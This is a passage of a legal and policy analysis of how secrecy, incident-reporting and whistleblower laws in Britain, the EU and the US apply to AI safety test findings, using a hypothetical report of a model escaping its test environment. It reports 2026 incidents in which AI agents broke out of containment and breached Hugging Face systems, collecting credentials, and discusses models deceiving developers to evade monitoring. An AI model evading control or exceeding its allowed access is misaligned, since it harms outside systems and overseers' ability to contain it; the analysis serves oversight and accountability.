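The Law Commission also recommended an independent commissioner to receive and investigate concerns that officials could not otherwise report without breaking the Act. An AISI official could then take both parts of the report to someone outside the department whose test had failed. The Commission also wanted to replace the requirement to prove damage in cases against officials with a test of the defendant's state of mind, which would have made prosecution easier. It thought two years might be too short a sentence for the most serious leaks.

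The Home Office rejected the case for a public-interest defence in a May 2021 consultation paper. It argued that officials can rarely judge whether the benefits of a disclosure outweigh the risks, and that the proposals could make damaging leaks harder to prevent. It also considered the existing law compatible with the right to free expression.

The first argument has some force. A tester at AISI might not know that GCHQ was using the flaw in Part B or that another government had supplied some of the details. By the time a jury considered the defence, any harm would already have been done. The argument is less persuasive for Part A, which reveals very little that an official could misjudge. The defence would also not excuse every well-meaning leak, since the defendant would have to prove that both the disclosure and its manner served the public.

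The Home Office's argument is much weaker against the commissioner. A commissioner with security clearance could see the whole file and ask GCHQ about risks the tester did not know about. The tester would not have to weigh those risks alone, and nothing would become public in the meantime. But the commissioner would still need the power to act quickly, because an investigation lasting several months would leave the faulty software in use.

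Parliament adopted only some of the Law Commission's recommendations. Those on espionage became part of the 2023 Act, according to the New Law Journal's *Law Commission's recommendations implemented in NSA 2023* (2023). In July 2026, the 1989 Act still did not provide for a public-interest defence or an independent commissioner, and its maximum sentence was still two years.

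## The EU AI Act's confidentiality rule and its reporting channels

British and American agencies need a developer's agreement to test its model, but the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require access. The Commission uses this power through its AI Office. Officials must keep most of what they learn confidential, although the Act itself does not make a leak a crime. EU law also protects some people who report breaches of the Act, including some who go to the press.

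### How the AI Office can evaluate a model

The AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under the provision, whose text is in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model counts as a systemic-risk model if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

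An investigation may begin with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment in June. The AI Office consults a board of national representatives and then asks the developer for access, which can include source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the detailed rules would also let officials demand a model's weights and access to the computers that host it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

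The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security and independent testing, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Mondaq described an Article 92 evaluation as a possible next step if the answers were insufficient.

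Two exemptions limit the AI Office's reach. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so a national intelligence agency can test a model under its own country's secrecy laws. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The AI Office may therefore be unable to demand an unreleased model, the kind AISI and CAISI often test. Both exemptions remain in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks the changes made in July 2026.

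### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts the Commission appoints, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain through that work. *Recital 167* lists the interests at stake: trade secrets and other business information, enforcement of the Act, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information.

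The article's protection of trade secrets does not extend to cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing. The article also does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The Commission can share confidential information with a foreign regulator that has agreed to protect it, so the AI Office could send a finding to a body such as AISI if the two had a suitable agreement.

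*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Regulators can get a developer's technical documentation, including its evaluation results, while the public gets only a summary of the content used to train the model. Regulators therefore get more than they would if developers could refuse them by citing trade secrets, but outsiders depend on what regulators do with the information.

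The Act sets no penalty for an official who breaches Article 78, since its fines apply mainly to companies. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, Commission staff can face penalties ranging from a written warning to dismissal with a reduced pension. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the dismissal of Bernard Connolly, a Commission official who had published, without the required permission, a book attacking European monetary policy. An outside expert could lose their contract and face a claim for damages.

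National criminal law may still apply. German law, for example, allows up to five years in prison for an official who reveals a secret and endangers important public interests by doing so. If the AI Office's finding is classified, a leak could also break a member state's laws on state secrets. But someone who leaks an unclassified finding is more likely to lose their job than to go to prison, and any prosecution would depend on the country. By contrast, the American secrecy statute sets a maximum sentence of ten years for the most comparable leaks, and the British statute sets a maximum of two.

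### Incident reports from developers

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

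| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Soares. Meta has not signed, so it is bound only by the Act's general duty to report promptly.

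The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Its definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, which are in the table because they come from the code. A model's escape from a test may therefore fall outside the legal duty to report if it does no serious damage.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but the Act may not have required it, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered the incident reportable but warned that future ones may not be. The Act's wording leaves room for both views because it is unclear whether a break-in that exposes data is "serious harm to property", and a developer could argue that the exemption for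 testing before release covers the incident. By October the incidents had become the first enforcement test of the EU's rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The reports go to the AI Office, just as California's incident reports go to a state office. Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, applies to the reports sent to the AI Office, and the Act does not require the office or the developer to publish them. OpenAI's public report on the break-in was a separate document.

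An outsider can ask for an incident report under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, regardless of any public interest in the report.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to add a limited duty to publish. It gave the AI Office more powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When the AI Office finds that such a system breaks the Act, or accepts binding commitments from the company, it must publish the decision and name the company, with regard for confidential information. The amendments do not require it to publish evaluation results or incident reports.

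### Three routes for whistleblowers

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Directive works through national laws and covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others. To be protected, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the laws the Directive covers.

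A person can report in three ways:

- **Internally.** Companies with at least 50 workers must provide a reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the person what they have done about it.
- **Externally.** A person may go straight to a regulator, without telling the employer first. The regulator normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Reports to an EU body such as the AI Office receive the same protection.
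- **Publicly.** A person may go to the press if an earlier external report brought no appropriate action in time. They may also do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", that a regulator would be unlikely to deal with it, or that an external report would expose them to retaliation.

An employer that punishes someone after a protected report must prove that it had another, justified reason. An employment contract cannot remove these rights. The Directive also lets a person disclose trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal the breach. US federal employees, by contrast, probably lose protection if they give a developer's trade secrets to a journalist.

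However, the Directive protects only reports of breaches, and a dangerous event is not always a breach. It also leaves national rules on classified information in place, so a whistleblower who reveals a classified evaluation cannot rely on the Directive to avoid prosecution.

AI Office staff have separate rules, because the Directive binds member states, not the EU's own institutions. The Staff Regulations protect officials who report illegal activity or serious professional misconduct to their superiors or to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If neither acts within a reasonable time, the official can go to a limited list of other recipients, which includes the President of the European Parliament and the European Ombudsman but not journalists.

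### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the AI Office launched an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the tool is for people with a professional connection to developers of general-purpose models, or to providers of certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names.

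Anonymity was especially important in the tool's first eight months, because the Directive did not yet automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. It still helps staff outside the EU, whose national law may not protect them from their employer. But a technical document that only a few people have seen may identify its sender, even when it is submitted anonymously.

Members of the public and companies that build on another developer's model have separate complaint channels. The public channel is not anonymous and does not accept complaints about general-purpose model obligations, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

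The Commission's description of the whistleblower tool includes no figures on its use, so nobody outside the AI Office can tell whether employees trust the tool or whether their reports have led to an investigation.

### How *Halet v. Luxembourg* weighs public interest

People the Directive does not protect can still invoke freedom of expression. The main case is *Halet v. Luxembourg*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2023. The court is not part of the EU, but its rulings bind every member state that is a party to the case, and the EU's own Charter gives freedom of expression the same meaning.

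In 2012 Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two accompanying letters. Another employee had already leaked many more documents about the companies' tax arrangements. PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg appeal court fined him €1,000. The court reasoned that his documents contained no essential new information, so their value to the public did not outweigh the harm to PwC.

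The Grand Chamber applied six criteria from an earlier case, *Guja v. Moldova* (2008):

- whether the person had another effective way to report
- whether the information was authentic
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how much the information served the public interest
- how much harm the disclosure caused
- how severe the punishment was

The judges found, by 12 votes to 5, that Luxembourg had violated Halet's freedom of expression. They held that information can serve the public interest by contributing to an existing debate, even if it reveals nothing illegal. They accepted that the disclosure had harmed PwC and breached professional secrecy, but gave more weight to the public interest in how multinationals pay tax.

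This test is more flexible than the Directive, since it does not always require a breach of the law. It is also less predictable, because a whistleblower cannot know in advance how judges will weigh the harm. Halet won more than ten years after he disclosed the documents.

The criteria can apply to state secrets too. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the same court ruled for an intelligence officer whom Romania had convicted after he revealed secret recordings from apparently illegal phone tapping. European human rights law therefore lets a court weigh the benefit of a particular leak, unlike Britain's Official Secrets Act. Leaking a technical description of a model's weakness would be much harder to defend than leaking evidence of illegal surveillance.

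### The example report in the EU

The model in the example is unreleased, so the AI Office might not have the power to test it. Suppose instead that the AI Office tested a model already on the EU market, that Part A describes the model as already on the market, and that nobody classified the report.

An AI Office official who gave Part A to a reporter would risk dismissal, because the finding came from an evaluation that Article 78 protects. The official could cite *Halet*, since evidence of another containment failure would contribute to the debate that the Hugging Face break-in started. But a court would also ask why the official had not used the internal channels or gone to the Ombudsman. The official would have a much weaker case for publishing Part B.

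If the AI Office's own test software failed, the developer may not have broken any rule, and the Directive might not protect an employee of the developer who reports the failure. Sending the AI Office a report it wrote itself would also achieve little. The employee would have a stronger case if the developer was using the same faulty software and had hidden a serious incident of its own. They could then report this through the whistleblower tool and attach Part B if the AI Office needed it to understand the breach.

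If attacks were likely within days, the employee might be able to go straight to the press with Part A. Publishing all of Part B would rarely be necessary to reveal the breach, so the Directive would probably not excuse it. An employee in California might have no protection under the Directive, even when reporting a breach of EU law.

The reporter has the most freedom, because Article 78 does not bind someone who merely receives a leak. If the developer sued over trade secrets, the reporter could rely on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, under which courts must reject a claim when the disclosure was an exercise of freedom of expression, including media freedom. A court would still have to decide how far that freedom extends to Part B. The exception applies to civil claims, so it would not prevent a prosecution under national secrecy law if the report were classified.

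The European Media Freedom Act would also make it harder for investigators to search the reporter's devices for the source. Since August 2025 it has generally required such searches to be justified by an overriding public interest and approved in advance by a judge or another independent authority, with an exception for urgent cases. The Privacy Protection Act gives American reporters a similar safeguard.

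## AI company staff under contracts, state laws and a federal bill

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign its exit papers, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It dropped the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Press coverage brought about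 these changes, without action by a court or regulator. The changes left in place ordinary confidentiality agreements, which are the most likely to cover a test result.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which six of them signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to create a way for employees to reach the board and regulators anonymously, and to accept open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets. They also wanted protection for employees who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed.

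### What a contract cannot forbid

Some reports to the authorities are lawful whatever the contract says. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule, partly by requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, raised similar concerns in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

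The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees broader protection. They are immune from liability under trade secrets law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California also bars employers from adopting rules that stop staff from reporting suspected violations to a government agency.

All of these rules depend on a suspected breach of the law, as does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Act could protect staff at a listed company with AI products, but only if their disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. An employee who reports that a model is dangerous, without alleging that anyone deceived investors, would probably not qualify. A court might refuse on public-policy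 grounds to enforce a contract that conceals a serious danger, but the employee would have to risk being sued to find out.

### Incident reports under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

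- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

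A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

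The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law. It also exempts employees' reports under its whistleblower provisions and the summaries that large developers send the state about risks from models they use internally. The Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From 2027 it must publish an annual report on the incidents, using only anonymised and combined information.

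SB 53 also requires developers to publish some documents, including a safety framework from each large developer and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

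The escape in the example report would probably not count as a critical safety incident. The model reached outside machines, but nobody died or was injured. The state could argue that the model had deceived the people monitoring it, but exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception, and the testers had given the model a hacking exercise.

### Staff protection in California, New York and Illinois

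SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes safety engineers, but it excludes independent contractors and salespeople who overhear the same facts.

The developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to fix it, and it may not punish an employee who does so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

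Sayidali and colleagues point out that the catastrophic-risk threshold is high. If an employee reasonably expects a model to disrupt one hospital and injure 20 people, that harm is too small to meet it. But the threshold applies to possible harm, so the employee does not have to wait until someone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is neither catastrophic nor illegal. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body,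 with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Since January 2025, the state's general whistleblower law has also covered staff who report substantial and specific dangers in good faith. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegality, but Illinois is also an exception. Both states' whistleblower laws are broader than California's on this point, although several of the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are headquartered in California.

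### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced a federal bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, said that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or researchers do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It is not limited to safety staff or to the largest developers. It protects reports about two things, as long as the person reasonably believes that the conduct qualifies:

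- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill's main innovation is the second half of its definition of an AI violation. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it the most important part because an employee would not have to identify a law that the employer had broken. The employee would, however, have to point to a failure to respond to a danger. If a company discovers a danger and deals with it properly, the bill does not clearly protect someone who reports only the danger.

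Employees could report to an appropriate regulatory official, the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act, but the list does not include journalists.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful employee would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No employment contract could remove these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

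Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that period applies to the lawsuit. The employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, under a procedure the bill borrows from an aviation whistleblower law that allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six years could therefore miss the first deadline.

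The burden of proof would be much the same as in federal employees' retaliation cases, including the employer's need for clear and convincing evidence.

### From amendment 6115 to December 2026

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. More than a dozen groups have backed the bill, including the National Employment Law Project and the digital rights group Public Knowledge, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office.

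In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route, proposing nearly identical protections in Senate amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them.

In late September Grassley also asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a full debate but that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending when Legal 500 described it on 5 November.

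Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and new limits on chip exports to China were among the main subjects, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The whistleblower protections had only been proposed as an amendment, so they might not be in the final text.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They may be receptive to S. 1792 for that reason and because it has sponsors from both parties.

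### The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national system for incident reports. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. They later split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

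The table compares the rules in U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with California's.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or loss of control | An incident only if it causes death or injury | An incident even if nobody is hurt |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
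| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports are exempt | No specific exemption for incident reports |

The broader definition would probably cover the example report. The bill does not define "loss of control", but a model that leaves its test environment and attacks outside machines fits the ordinary meaning. The developer's duty would apply even though a government agency ran the test, because the duty starts when the developer learns the facts, and the agency had given it the report.

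The bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers material from independent safety assessments, which a different section requires, but not incident reports. A person could therefore request an incident report, and the Commerce Department could withhold it only under the Act's ordinary exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. The department would have to limit access to officials who need a report for their work. From 2028, it would send Congress and the president an annual summary that doesn't identify any company.

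This confidentiality conflicts with one of the sponsors' arguments. Responding to that week's news of a model breaking out of its developer's test environment, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. Under the bill, the government would learn of a similar incident within three days, but the public might see it only counted in a yearly total.

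A developer's employees and members of the public could use the same confidential channel as developers. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from anyone else, so an employee's warning might go unread.

The bill also would not protect the employee's job. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but they were later removed. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, calls the removal odd because the bill creates a channel that employees could use but leaves them exposed to dismissal. Obernolte could answer that he already supports S. 1792's protections, since he co-sponsors the House version. The two bills would work well together, but Congress could pass one without the other.

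Passing only the FRONTIER Act might leave some staff worse off. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* describes a ban on new state laws about transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting at frontier developers, but does not list whistleblower protections among the banned subjects. However, the sponsors' summary reportedly names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws that the bill would override. If a court decided that this included SB 53's staff provisions, California's safety employees would lose those protections without a replacement. New York's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws are less likely to be overridden because neither is specific to AI.

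In LegiScan's September record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill had not advanced beyond its first referrals to two House committees. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues summarise Politico's reporting that, by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill, making it much less likely to weaken California's protections. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. None of these reported changes would restore the whistleblower provisions.

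### A lawful danger in the example report

Suppose the developer in the example uses the same faulty software to isolate its own tests. Its managers read the unclassified report and decide to keep using the software until after the model launches. No law forbids this, but an employee who received the report thinks another escape is likely and wants to warn someone outside the company.

Existing federal law gives this employee very little protection. The immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports of something like fraud. The statute that protects federal contractors' staff may not cover employees of a developer that only lends the government a model.

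The employee probably belongs to the group that California's law covers, since the company shared the report with them so that they could respond to it. The law also covers this kind of danger, because the model evaded control and carried out a cyberattack. The scale of the danger is harder to establish, because the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that another escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that can break into hospital or power networks might meet that test, but one that reached a few poorly protected servers probably would not.

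The employee may have an easier argument under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If this company's framework promises secure test environments, keeping software it knows is faulty might violate SB 53. The employee could then report a violation without having to show a catastrophic risk.

An employee in New York would need to show only a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They should normally raise the danger with the company first, which they may already have done in this case. They could then go to any public body, including CAISI.

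S. 1792 would fit these facts well, because the managers know about the danger and have chosen not to fix it. But the employee would be safer reporting to a member of Congress or the Attorney General than to CAISI. CAISI tests models and develops standards but does not regulate anyone, so a company could argue that CAISI is not a "regulatory or law enforcement agency".

The employee should also be careful about what to attach. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act". If Part B describes the company's own test systems, the company could claim that handing it over broke trade secrets law, and the 2016 immunity might not apply because the employee is not reporting a crime or other violation. A court might well reject that claim, since the bill would have little value if employees could not explain the danger. Until a court did so, the cautious option would be to send Part A with a plain description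 of the managers' decision.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the employee could send both parts to the Under Secretary confidentially, but the company could still fire the employee unless another law prohibited it.

### The same danger in a classified report

If the government classified both parts, none of these laws would permit the employee to disclose them. S. 1792 does not mention classified information, but it protects only lawful acts, which has much the same effect as excluding classified disclosures. An employee who emailed the report to a senator's office with no cleared staff would probably be breaking secrecy law and would therefore lose the bill's protection.

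The requirement does allow disclosure through authorised channels, such as the congressional intelligence committees. An employee who could lawfully take the report to one of those committees would also meet S. 1792's test, because the bill protects reports to any committee of Congress. But Congress's procedures for disclosing intelligence secrets were written for the agencies' employees and contractors, and the developer's employee may be neither. In that case the employee would need official permission or legal advice before taking the document anywhere.

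SB 53 has no procedure for classified information. It names federal authorities as possible recipients, but a state, whether California, New York or Illinois, cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. NIST's testing agreements are unpublished, so an employee cannot tell whether one overrides the protection.

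The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules do not mention classified information either. The bill would let developers make redactions for national security reasons, but only in documents they publish. It would require the Under Secretary to guard incident reports, but it would not require a channel approved for classified material. A developer that learned of a loss of control from a classified report would have to report it within 72 hours, without instructions on how to do so lawfully.

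If the employee knew independently that the company used the faulty software, and that fact was not classified, they could still tell a member of Congress about the software without mentioning the government's test. S. 1792 would protect that report if the employee could show a specific danger without the secret evidence. That could be hard, because the test result may be the best proof that the software fails.

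### Objections to S. 1792

Sayidali and colleagues write that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. This is their reply to the objection a company might raise, that the phrase is too vague and would let an employee turn any disagreement about a product launch into a legal claim. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that Congress has also passed whistleblower protections for workers in particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978.

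The case law should reassure companies more than employees. Under the Park Police test for the same phrase, a researcher who fears that the next generation of models might become uncontrollable could struggle to show that the harm was likely enough or would come soon enough. The bill would better protect reports of a concrete problem, such as a known software flaw, than reports of some of the long-term risks that worried the signatories of the 2024 letter.

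Supporters also want the bill to cover more people. AIWI, a group that helps AI whistleblowers, rates it highly against best practice but notes that it covers no one beyond employees, former employees and independent contractors. The EU's directive also protects job applicants, for example. Still, the bill would protect many more people than SB 53 does.

The bill's double back pay is a strong remedy for someone who lives on a salary, but Kokotajlo stood to lose equity, which the bill never mentions. Its ban on discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" might stop a company from cancelling a former employee's shares, and a court could award damages for the loss, but those damages would not be doubled. The bill also offers no reward like those the SEC pays for information about securities fraud.

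Proving retaliation may remain difficult. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. S. 1792 would require a company in such a dispute to produce strong evidence for its explanation, but the employee would still have to pay for a lawyer and might wait years for a verdict.

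The bill also leaves out the 2024 letter's last request, protection for people who go public after other routes fail. There is a good argument for this limit in the case of Part B, which officials usually have a duty to protect and reporters do not, but the argument is weaker for Part A. An employee who warned the company, an agency and a senator about the faulty software and got no answer would still lose the bill's protection by giving that one page to a newspaper.

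## The evidence on whether secrecy deters incident reporting

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether secrecy laws stop people who test AI models from reporting safety incidents. The only evidence is indirect and comes from the dates of known incidents, surveys of other workers, and the experience of aviation. This evidence suggests that fear of punishment keeps some people silent, but secrecy laws do not explain the longest delays of 2026.

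### Delays in five incidents

Enough dates are public to compare five incidents from 2026. In the table, the delay before discovery runs from the start of the event, and the later delays run from the day the developer or tester discovered it.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to a victim or authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's own test | 25–28 July | 28 July (3 days) | GitHub, before 4 August (within 7 days) | 4 August, by AISI (7 days) |
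| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (1 day) | 16 July, by Hugging Face, without knowing the culprit; 21 July, by OpenAI (2 days) |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July (about 3 to 4 months) | 27 July (3 days) | 30 July, by Anthropic (6 days) |
| Google's Gemini | May | Late July (about 2 to 3 months) | Dates not public | 18 September, by the Wall Street Journal (7 to 8 weeks) |
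| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days) | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister (at least 43 days) |

Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found its connection to the attack four days later, when its investigators came across Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected.

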